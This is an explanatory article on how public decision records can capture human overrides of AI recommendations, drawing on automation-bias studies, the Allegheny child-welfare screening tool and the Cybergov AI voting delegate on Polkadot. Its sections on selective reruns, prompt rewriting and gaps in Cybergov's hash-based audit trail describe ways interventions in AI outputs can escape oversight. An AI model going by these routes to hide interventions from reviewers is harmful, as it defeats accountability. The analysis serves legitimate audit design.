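# Recording human overrides of AI recommendations in public decision records

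## What an override is and what a public record shows

Public authorities, investors and online organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions, but a person makes the final choice. A judge sees a risk score before a bail hearing, a fund manager receives advice on a shareholder vote, and in some blockchain communities a language model drafts the vote itself. An override occurs when the person decides differently from what the AI recommended. The public account of the decision often gives only the outcome.

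Suppose a city's grants board has to vote on a request for money to repair a community hall. An AI system processes the application and recommends voting against it. The official who holds the vote reads the same file, disagrees, and votes for it, and the minutes record only that vote.

Those minutes do not show that a machine took part. A reader who knows that the board uses an AI system is arguably worse off, because they will naturally guess that the system recommended what the board did. If the repair turns out to be a waste of money, that reader will count it as the system's mistake. Reading more minutes does not help much, because over a hundred votes, an official who followed every recommendation could leave the same record as one who rejected thirty.

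### The terms

A recommendation is the option that an AI system or other scoring tool proposes before a person decides. It can be a word like "against", or a risk score, such as five out of six, if a rule ties that score to a course of action.

An override is a human decision that replaces or changes the recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes an air traffic control example in which the controller can accept a recommendation as it stands, override it and use their own judgement, or modify it, for example by adjusting the parameters of a proposed solution. The distinction between replacing and modifying matters less for a public record, because either way the final decision differs from the one the system proposed. An official who approves a grant of 60,000 when the system recommended 100,000 has also overridden the recommendation. The override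 rate is the share of recommendations that people override.

An override requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can change, each machine output before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews results in the aggregate. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on automated decision-making, separates human involvement while a decision is being made from human intervention after a machine has decided, when the affected person asks for a review. A reversal at that later stage deserves its own record, but it is not an override because the machine's output was already a decision rather than a proposal.

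The public decision record is the account of a decision that outsiders can see, such as a voting record, a court order or published minutes. An internal log is kept by the organisation and normally closed to outsiders. The two can differ greatly in detail. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, the vendor of a shareholder voting tool writes that its software records a rationale each time a user confirms or overrides a recommendation. A fund could keep that whole log and still publish only its votes "for" and "against".

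Some of this gap may be deliberate and defensible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) is a proposal about decisions to release and scale up the most advanced AI systems. It would give a supervisor the full record of each decision and the public a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and what happened. The summary would omit challengers' names so that a junior employee can object without being penalized.

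The last term is explanation, a stated reason for following or overriding a recommendation. It is separate from the fact that someone followed or overrode the recommendation, and much of the disagreement about override records concerns the explanation.

### Four things an organisation can disclose

The grants board could print, in addition to "for", that it used AI, what the AI recommended, that a person departed from the recommendation, and why, without printing everything.

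| Entry in the minutes | What a reader still cannot learn |
|---|---|
| "For. The board used an AI system." | What the system recommended |
| "For. AI recommendation: against." | Whether a person's judgement accounts for the difference |
| "For. AI recommendation: against. The voting official overrode it." | Why the official disagreed |
| "For. AI recommendation: against. The voting official overrode it because the applicant has since replaced the builder." | Whether that was the real reason, and a good one |

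The second entry usually reveals an override, but a mismatch between recommendation and vote can have other causes. A clerk may have typed the wrong word, or the system may have produced a second output that nobody published. If the recommendation is a score, the reader also needs the rule that turns scores into actions. Without that rule, a published "five out of six" next to "release" shows very little about whether there was an override.

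Disclosure that AI was used is the least demanding of the four, and even that is often disputed. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes a House of Lords bill that would have made public authorities keep a public register of AI-enabled decisions. The bill listed automatic logs as a separate duty, so an authority could in principle have appeared on the register while keeping its logs private. The bill passed the Lords in February 2025, but Shoosmiths thought it unlikely to go further without government support.

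An organisation can also report that it overrode AI recommendations without publishing the recommendations themselves, for example by giving an annual override rate. The *Governance Integrity Framework for Delegated Systems*, a failed September 2025 proposal on the Polkadot blockchain, whose token holders vote on common spending, would have required more than a rate. Any AI delegate (a system that votes with other people's tokens) would have had to disclose whether human oversight exists, how far and under what conditions a human can override it, and the history of human interventions. The required oversight disclosures did not include a reason for each intervention.

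A recent American case illustrates how little the outcome alone reveals. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting project of the Trump administration, directed the termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants. The Miami Herald reported that a former employee testified to using ChatGPT to pick out grants related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) without defining the term in his prompts, and that the results went into a spreadsheet alongside the recommendations of the agency's own staff. The spreadsheets were internal logs in the sense above, and they became public because grant recipients and scholarly bodies sued. The court released them on 6 March 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. Two months later, as Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) recounts, a federal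 judge blocked the terminations as unconstitutional. A list of cancelled grants would not have shown where ChatGPT's results differed from the staff's recommendations, or which prevailed.

### Abstentions, reruns and changed instructions

Several other events look like overrides, or take their place.

The word "abstain" in a voting record does not show whether an official overrode a recommendation. Cybergov, a system of three language models that its developer built to vote on Polkadot proposals, abstains by design when a proposal relies heavily on external links, because the linked documents could change after the vote. The models can also abstain for other reasons, and in one rationale that Cybergov published, a model abstained because the item was a correction notice that asked for no money. An operator who lets such a vote through has followed the recommendation. An official who abstains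 after the system recommended "against" has overridden it. If the system crashed and the official abstained for lack of advice, there was no recommendation to override.

Asking the same system the same question again (a rerun) can change the answer, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict. The share was only about 5% on the typical task, but it exceeded 20% on 28% of the tasks. This was something of a stress test, since the paired responses were close in quality and the models are not recent.

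Suppose an AI system recommends "against" in four runs out of five and "for" in the other, and that the runs are independent. Someone who wants to vote "for" and is prepared to run the system up to five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). If that person keeps the "for" output and deletes the rest, the record will show a recommendation of "for" and a vote of "for".

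An official can achieve the same more directly by changing the instructions, or prompt, which is the text that sets out what a language model should do and weigh. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that even a paraphrase can produce dramatically different results. When Yagubyan substituted a prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. An official who wants a "for" on the community hall could add a sentence about the value of neighbourhood facilities and run the system again, so that the first output anyone else sees is "for".

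Selectively rerunning an AI system or rewriting its prompt can hide a human intervention. In an ordinary override, the recommendation and the decision differ, and a careful record can show both. When an official reruns the system or rewrites the prompt to get a preferred answer, human judgement shapes the recommendation itself, so it matches the decision and no override is counted. Publishing the recommendation then makes matters worse, because the official's own preference looks like independent machine advice.

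The same problem arises when researchers use language models to classify data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who rewords the instructions, adjusts the settings and reruns the model until the wanted result appears, then reports only the final configuration. Readers cannot distinguish this result from an honest finding. They may even reproduce it, since the reported prompt may well give the same answer again on the reported model. In the paper's test, which used questions with known answers, seven configurations produced a false result on one model, and six of the seven did not do so on the next model released. A published prompt and output can therefore be genuine and still leave out important information about the attempts that came before.

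Not every rerun is suspect. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) mentions a study that queried its model repeatedly until it returned a number, perhaps only to get a usable format. The paper's objection is that nobody can check whether discarding answers introduced a bias if the discarded answers aren't reported. Cybergov's developer took requests for a new vote and suggestions for changes to the prompts in public. He also ran the models on public machines that number each run, so a gap in the numbers could point to runs he had not accounted for.

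Somebody has to write an AI system's instructions, so it would be odd to call every edit to them an override. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026, does not count the design of a system as meaningful human involvement in a decision, because design happens long before any particular case and cannot directly alter its outcome. By the same reasoning, an edit does intervene in a case if somebody makes it with that case in mind while the outcome is still open. Outsiders will not always find it easy to tell the two kinds of edit apart. In May 2025 somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and promised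 to publish its prompts from then on. No official decision depended on Grok's answers, but users had been reading one person's instruction as the output of the model.

### What the record is for

How much of this an organisation should record depends on the record's purpose. Three purposes come up repeatedly, and they require different information.

One purpose of a public record is accountability to the people a decision affects. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the system's operator, when the central question is whether the person subject to the judgement has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. If an official refused a grant that the AI had recommended approving, the applicant would want to know, but could not find out from an internal log they cannot see.

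Another purpose of recording overrides is to correct the system. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes that organisations record approvals, overrides and corrective interventions so that they can find points of failure and keep them from recurring. If officials keep rejecting the system's advice on community halls, either the system or the officials are making a mistake, and a log helps to find out which. The log can stay internal for this purpose, but it must include the recommendation and preferably the reason for the override. Hidden reruns are particularly damaging here because the operator discards the outputs an engineer would want to examine.

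The remaining purpose is to provide evidence that human review is real, which can be doubted because of how people treat machine advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject machine advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without independently judging it, whether from misplaced trust, lack of time or indifference.

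In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, stakeholders said that a key challenge was demonstrating that human involvement is more than a token. Overrides are some evidence of this, since a person who sometimes departs from the advice evidently has the power to do so. But a count of overrides is ambiguous. A low rate could come from a careful reviewer of an excellent system or from someone who approves every recommendation without assessing it, and a high rate could reflect good judgement or aversion to the system. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. That calls for some record of the cases in which the official agreed. It may also call for a record of the circumstances. *Human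 Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 post on a European Commission discussion site, observes that many organisations can show that somebody overrode a recommendation, but far fewer can show what that person saw at the time or whether intervention was still possible.

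## Evidence on how people use machine advice

What readers can learn from an override record depends on how well people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Psychologists have studied how people use machine advice since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and later among recruiters, hotline workers and civil servants. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

### Measuring automation bias

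In the standard experiment, researchers give people a decision aid that is usually right but deliberately wrong in a few cases, along with enough other information for a careful person to notice the errors. They then count how often people follow the wrong advice. Without the other information, following a bad recommendation would not be evidence of bias, because people would have no way to check it.

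If the grants board's AI system recommends approving an application although the budget in the same file plainly does not add up, an official who approves it commits an error of commission. If the system normally flags suspicious invoices but misses a forged one, an official who no longer reads invoices will miss it too, which is an error of omission. A record of recommendations and overrides helps mainly with errors of commission. An error of omission may leave no entry, since the system recommended nothing and the official decided nothing.

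A raw count of errors overstates the problem, because people also make mistakes without advice. The better experiments therefore include a group that does the same task unaided. The harm from wrong advice is then

P(error | wrong advice) − P(error | no advice),

or the share of people who err when the aid misleads them, minus the share who would have erred anyway. Algorithm aversion needs its own measure, which is the share of correct recommendations that people reject.

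An override rate measures neither quantity. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. One official rejects all ten wrong ones and ten sound ones. Another rejects twenty sound ones and none of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 20%, but the first makes ten mistakes and the second makes thirty. The system alone would also have made ten, so the first official did no better than the system despite catching all its errors.

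Researchers in a laboratory know which recommendations were wrong, but a public office usually does not know at the time and may never find out. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, and the few usable cases from real offices deserve close attention.

### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center did much of the early work. Cockpits suited their research because automated systems there already navigated, planned fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed malfunctions, and pilots could still check those systems against the instruments. In one experiment, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it had a much lower response rate than those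 who relied on the instruments alone.

*Automation* compared performance on identical events with and without an aid, and attributed the omission errors to the presence of the aid because the unaided group did not show the same inattention. This rules out the explanation that people are simply careless with dull monitoring tasks. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly, so whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much harm a missed failure causes.

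Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots as well as students. In *Automation Bias*, pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace many of the dials, flew scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But when the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who personally felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may not have caused this, because careful pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments.

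The same pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that never appeared. This is a problem for anyone who wants officials to explain their decisions afterwards. A pilot who sincerely recalls a confirming cue will give a coherent but false reason for following the machine.

Accountability looked more promising in other experiments. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested it as a remedy with two groups of participants and reported that it helped. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then varied what people had to answer for in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the task did not bring the same improvement.

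An official who must answer for the accuracy of every decision has a reason to check the advice, whether or not they end up agreeing with it. A one-sided explanation rule, which requires a reason for overriding a recommendation but none for following it, makes the official answerable for disagreement. The cockpit experiments did not test such a rule. It could plausibly discourage checking, because the official can avoid the extra work by agreeing. A medical trial of written justifications for antibiotic prescriptions comes closer to testing it.

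Laboratory conditions also differ from those of a public record. A student in an experiment can be fairly sure that somebody will look at the results, but an official may reasonably expect that nobody will read the minutes. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and that surprisingly little concerns people working with automation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) nevertheless treats the finding as important for experts with high public visibility, such as elected judges. If this is right, publishing who followed which recommendation might itself improve the decisions, at least where outsiders read the record.

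### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others set stricter requirements, such as Washington State's rule that government agencies may use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

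Green thinks these policies are popular because they seem to settle an old dilemma. Citizens want officials to apply the same rules to everybody but also to take individual circumstances into account. An algorithm is supposed to be consistent and a human reviewer flexible, so combining them appears to offer both. But this works only if the reviewer can tell when to depart from the algorithm.

Green reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably perform the oversight required of them, which is the first flaw he finds in these policies. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can do this. When official documents do refer to research on how people use algorithms, they usually express reservations, particularly about over-reliance.

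The second flaw is that if human review works badly but the law treats it as a safeguard, agencies can adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. When a flawed algorithm harms somebody, the vendor and the agency can also blame the low-level employee who had the power to override it. A public override record could make this worse if it names the employee who approved a bad recommendation but not the people who bought the system.

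Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution, without abolishing human review or banning algorithms. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate at all, and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed public review. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

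Override records would still be needed under the proposal, because an agency that has to show that its staff catch errors needs data on what the system recommended and what the staff did, perhaps from a trial run. But Green's argument does undermine the idea that a record of human approvals proves that oversight is effective, since the approvals show only that a person made the final decision.

The argument's first step is the most open to challenge. In experiments, people often fail to catch errors, but trained staff who know their work may behave differently when a child's safety could depend on the answer.

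### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker takes each report and decides whether to send it for investigation ("screen it in"). In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to estimate the risk to the children concerned.

For each child, the tool uses one statistical model to estimate the chance that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and another to estimate the chance of a further report. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest score for any child on either model. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still override this recommendation and close the case, but only with a supervisor's approval.

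Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the models had worked with incorrect inputs and call workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. The errors were mostly small. De-Arteaga and her co-authors realised that this resembled the standard laboratory experiment, in which wrong advice is mixed with right advice, but in a setting where introducing errors deliberately would have been unethical. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers saw and did. After removing cases in which workers had no discretion, they had 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

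The workers paid some attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases that the correctly calculated model would label mandatory, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

| What the worker saw | Share of cases screened in |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown in error | 57% |
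| Score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | Around 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of those that the tool displayed by mistake, even though every such override needed a supervisor's approval. The first figure includes the mistaken labels, so the gap in override rates between correct and mistaken labels must be wider than nine points. Workers still followed most of the mistaken labels. Some of those decisions may have been right, since a lower score does not prove that a family needs no visit.

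The evidence on scores that were too low is stronger. Workers screened these cases in about twice as often as other cases with similar displayed scores, which suggests that they had noticed something the score did not reflect. The results of later visits support this. Among visited families with scores of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, against 15% of the others. These results cover only families that were visited, so they cannot show how many endangered children the workers missed.

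Call workers were less likely to correct scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the highest band, De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find a similarly clear difference between how workers treated overestimated and correct scores. Workers may be more alert to the risk of leaving a child in danger than to the risk of sending an investigator unnecessarily. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland sentencing in which people had miscalculated the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. In both settings people corrected errors in one direction better than in the other, and a single overall correction rate would hide that difference.

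The Allegheny results may not show that workers detected the tool's errors. Among cases that should have received the mandatory label, workers screened in nearly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and her colleagues infer that workers used other information to recognise these cases, but workers who ignored the score would have produced the same pattern. Decisions shifted after the tool was introduced, which suggests that workers did not ignore it completely. They may have relied on the score when a call was vague and disregarded it when the caller had told them enough, which would be sensible but not quite the same as detecting an error.

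Even on that reading, the study is a serious counterexample to the view that people cannot oversee algorithms. It also depended on unusually good records. The researchers needed the score each worker had seen, the inputs for calculating the correct score, and the worker's decision. If the county had kept only the decisions, nobody could have established whether its staff caught the fault. De-Arteaga and her co-authors remark that such faults are common but that organisations are rarely open about them.

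### Advice that matches a preference

People can also show selective adherence, accepting a recommendation more readily when it matches a stereotype they hold about the group concerned. The override rate may then look acceptable even when overrides are unfairly distributed across groups. There was little sign of this in Allegheny. After the tool was introduced, investigations of the highest-risk cases rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty. Studies of bail courts have been less reassuring.

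*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert.

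In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the selective adherence disappeared too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the timing mattered, because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently reached its peak. The tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, and officials who had just seen this may have been unusually alert to bias. If so, awareness of bias can help, but officials may behave differently when there has been no recent scandal.

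These experiments made a different comparison from the cockpit studies, so they do not refute them. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants could have relied too much on both kinds of advice. That would still be a problem for a public authority, and replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not solve it.

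The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As loan applicants, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much to give back. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" one left them out.

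In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic contributed. They also knew whether their model took gender and nationality into account. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

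Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Yet the models changed who was chosen. Without advice, participants favoured women over men. With the fair model, this difference disappeared, and with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, participants discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Participants knew which model they had, but were no more likely to follow the fair one than the generic one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight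 alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

A log of the experiment would show people departing from the advice in nearly half of even the clearer cases, which a reader could easily take as proof of independent review. Sorting the same log by the applicants' gender would show that the generic model's bias had still reached the final decisions. People can override a system often without correcting its characteristic error, and only a comparison of outcomes across groups would reveal this.

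It is less clear how far the professionals used overrides to serve their own prejudices. The paper concludes that they overrode the fair model partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. The preferences participants had stated beforehand did predict their choices, but had about the same influence whether a participant used the fair model, the generic model or none. The models thus seem to have neither strengthened nor weakened people's own biases.

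The experiment is limited because its applicants were strangers described by six characteristics and its tasks only loosely resemble a job or a loan. The researchers interviewed 13 participants afterwards, who said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A paid online game has no company guidelines, so real recruiters might follow a recommendation more often if their employer expected it.

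### When people catch errors

The most important condition is probably access to information that does not come from the machine. Allegheny's call workers had heard the call and could open the original administrative records, which still held the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and her co-authors do not know whether workers who had never decided without a score would have done as well. If not, the quality of review could decline slowly while the written procedure stays the same.

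Experience offers only partial protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong recommendations on breast scans. Accuracy fell at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the advice. De-Arteaga and her co-authors review earlier studies that link over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure. An official who has thirty seconds for each file, rather than ten minutes, will probably read the recommendation and little else.

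How people respond to machine advice also depends on the kind of question. Research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in an aircraft system, which have a right answer that a person could discover. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in research on forecasts, such as sales or a student's future grades. A forecast can be wrong even when the method behind it is sound, and people who see an algorithm repeat a mistake come to rely on it less. Someone who overrides a forecast cannot check their judgement against a fact in the file, and may be correcting an error or reacting to the last one they remember.

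Feedback could help people distinguish the two, but many never receive it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they did not learn whether they or the AI had been right, and asked for better guidance on when to override. Some control over the output can also reduce people's aversion to algorithms. In experiments that De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite, people knowingly gave up some accuracy to be able to adjust an algorithm's result. This is an argument for letting officials modify a recommendation as well as reject it, provided the record keeps the original.

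The evidence is less clear on whether an explanation from the machine helps. The Allegheny tool gave only a number. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think workers might have spotted the fault sooner if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records. Neither that tool nor the models in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were language models, which often give a fluent rationale with each recommendation. Officials seem more likely to skip the original material when they use language models, because a good summary of a grant application gives a busy official a reason not to open the application.

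A reader of an override record may therefore learn more from the circumstances of the review than from the override rate. Agreement with the system carries some weight if the official assessed the application from the original documents and was accountable for the accuracy of the decision. An official who saw only the system's summary had little chance of noticing what it left out.

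## Cybergov, an AI delegate that votes on the Polkadot blockchain

For every vote Cybergov cast, its developer set out to publish the text the language models read, each model's answer, and the code that queried the models.

Polkadot is a blockchain, a database that many independent computers share and that nobody can alter unnoticed. The owners of its token, DOT, hold referendums on changes to the network and on spending from a common treasury. Anyone can start any number of referendums, and according to Polkadot's introduction to the system, perhaps thousands could run at once. Few people have time to read them all, so a token holder can lend voting power to a delegate, who votes on the holder's behalf.

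The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot's development, lent votes to selected delegates through a programme called Decentralized Voices. *Countdown to August 5* (2025), the call for applications to the programme's fifth group, required applicants to publish a post explaining how they decide on their votes. The foundation accepted Karim, who wrote in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* that his personal convictions were irrelevant because he would only operate an AI system and submit whatever it decided.

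### From proposal to vote

Every hour, a program checks for new referendums and saves the text of each one from Subsquare, a website where people read and discuss proposals. A language model with neutral instructions then answers some simple questions about the proposal, and the program limits the length of the material. Karim planned a two-day delay before this step so that proposers could finish their text, but had not yet switched it on when he described the system.

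Three language models receive the same material with different instructions. In Karim's application, "Balthazar" was to consider Polkadot's long-term growth and market position, "Caspar" the health of the treasury and developer activity, and "Melchior" security and decentralisation. Caspar and Melchior seem to have swapped roles before the system went live. In a trial vote, Melchior's rationale was about helping Polkadot to thrive and Caspar's was about making it last. The swap did not necessarily change any result, but someone who had read only the application would misunderstand the concerns behind these two models' votes.

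Each model chooses Aye, Nay or Abstain and gives a rationale. If at least two agree, their choice becomes the vote, and if all three differ, the system abstains. The system then sends the vote to the blockchain and posts the rationales as a comment under the referendum. The comment also gives the count, so readers can see whether the models were unanimous. Delegates in the programme had to publish a rationale for every vote, so the requirement would have applied equally to a vote that Karim cast by hand and one that followed the models.

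The write-up of Cybergov justifies the use of three models by comparing them to a small jury. If each model judges soundly with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two judge soundly is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each model is right with probability 0.6 and their errors are independent, at least two of the three are right with probability about 0.65. If each is right with probability 0.7, this rises to about 0.78. Independence is doubtful because the models all read the same prepared text, and an omission in it could mislead all three. They also have different priorities, so they can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Karim thought this version of Cybergov could assess whether a proposal looked good, but not whether the people behind it would deliver.

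The correction notice on which the models abstained shows that such a system can miss the point. The notice appears to be the referendum titled *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard*, which somebody had submitted by mistake. In the rationales that Cybergov published, one model called it nonsensical to vote either way. A comment below them reads "voted NAY as requested by the proposer". A sensible operator who read along might well have changed the abstention to a Nay. There is no sign that Karim did, and little depended on the vote.

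### How outsiders can check a vote

Whoever publishes a record's files could replace them later, so Cybergov uses hashes to make such changes detectable. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a modern procedure such as SHA-256, which Cybergov uses, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The hash identifies the file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it.

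For each vote, the program hashes what the models read and what they answered. It lists these hashes in a file called the manifest, along with the code version, and then hashes the manifest. The manifest's hash goes on the blockchain in the same transaction as the vote. It also appears in the public log of the run on GitHub, which hosts software projects and can run their programs on its own servers. Karim chose GitHub because he expected people to accuse him of secretly controlling the votes if he queried the models from his own machines.

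A reader can download the files, compute their hashes and compare them with the manifest. They can then hash the manifest and compare the result with the string on the blockchain. If everything matches, nobody has changed the files since the vote. This does not show that the files led to the vote, because a person could vote however they liked and attach the hash of any files. The GitHub log provides most of the missing evidence, since it shows that a particular run produced the manifest. The reader still has to trust GitHub and the companies that supply the models' answers. Rerunning the models would not confirm those answers, because the same model may answer differently on different hardware, as Karim conceded in his application.

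Karim acknowledged that he could forge the inputs, but said others could detect this because the forged text would be among the published files. Detecting it would require someone to compare those files with the original proposal. That can be difficult because Polkadot proposals are hosted on ordinary websites, where proposers can edit them after submission. A difference could therefore come from either the operator or the proposer.

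The public run also covers only part of the process. The program downloads and prepares the proposal on a machine that Karim controls, and the public run on GitHub starts only when the three models vote. The run numbers are a good check on repeated votes, but they do not cover the preparation. An operator could have the neutral model describe a proposal several times and pass on the most favourable description, or rehearse the whole vote in private before starting the official run. Nothing suggests that Karim did either, and he had little reason to, but the design would not reveal it.

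| What an operator might do | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|
| Cast a different vote from the one the models chose | The vote on the blockchain contradicts the hashed result |
| Alter the proposal before the models read it | The published input differs from the original text |
| Repeat the public run until the result suits | Extra or missing run numbers |
| Repeat the preparation until the description suits | Only a slanted description, if someone reads it closely |
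| Rehearse in private, then change the instructions | A change in the published code, but not the reason for it |

The first row describes an ordinary override, which Cybergov makes easier to detect than most meeting minutes do. The models' choice is public and fixed at the moment of voting, so a contrary vote by the operator would be easy to spot. But the record has no place for the operator to say that he stepped in or why, so an outsider who found a mismatch would have to work out whether it came from the operator's decision or a software fault.

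### The promise not to intervene

Karim promised in his application to act only as the executor of the system, and called any deviation a "public breach" of the experiment's principles. Someone asked whether he had an override, for instance if a critical fact came out after the system had voted. None of the nine replies in the thread answers the question.

The later write-up of Cybergov repeats that no one intervenes between the program fetching a proposal and posting its comment. But it also directs requests for a new vote to a public issue tracker (a list of reported problems), and Karim explained below the write-up that a vote could be triggered again at any time after a glitch or if the models "really output nonsense". The two commitments are compatible in a narrow sense because a machine would also produce the second vote, but a person would have to decide that the first was nonsense.

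That decision can bias the results even if everyone acts in good faith. A proposer who has lost money because of a Nay has a strong reason to complain, whereas hardly anybody will complain about an Aye on a mediocre proposal. Suppose the system would approve a certain proposal in three runs out of ten. If every Nay leads to one new vote and the runs are independent, the chance of approval rises from 30% to 51% (1 − 0.7²). Making the request in public helps because other people can object, but requests will still come mostly from people who want a Nay overturned.

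A re-vote also has to leave the first vote readable, but at launch every comment linked to the latest vote on its proposal. After a re-vote, the link in the original comment would lead to the new vote's files. The original hash would still be on the blockchain and would not match these files, so a reader could tell that something had changed, but would need the old files to find out what. Karim planned a script to point old comments to the right vote.

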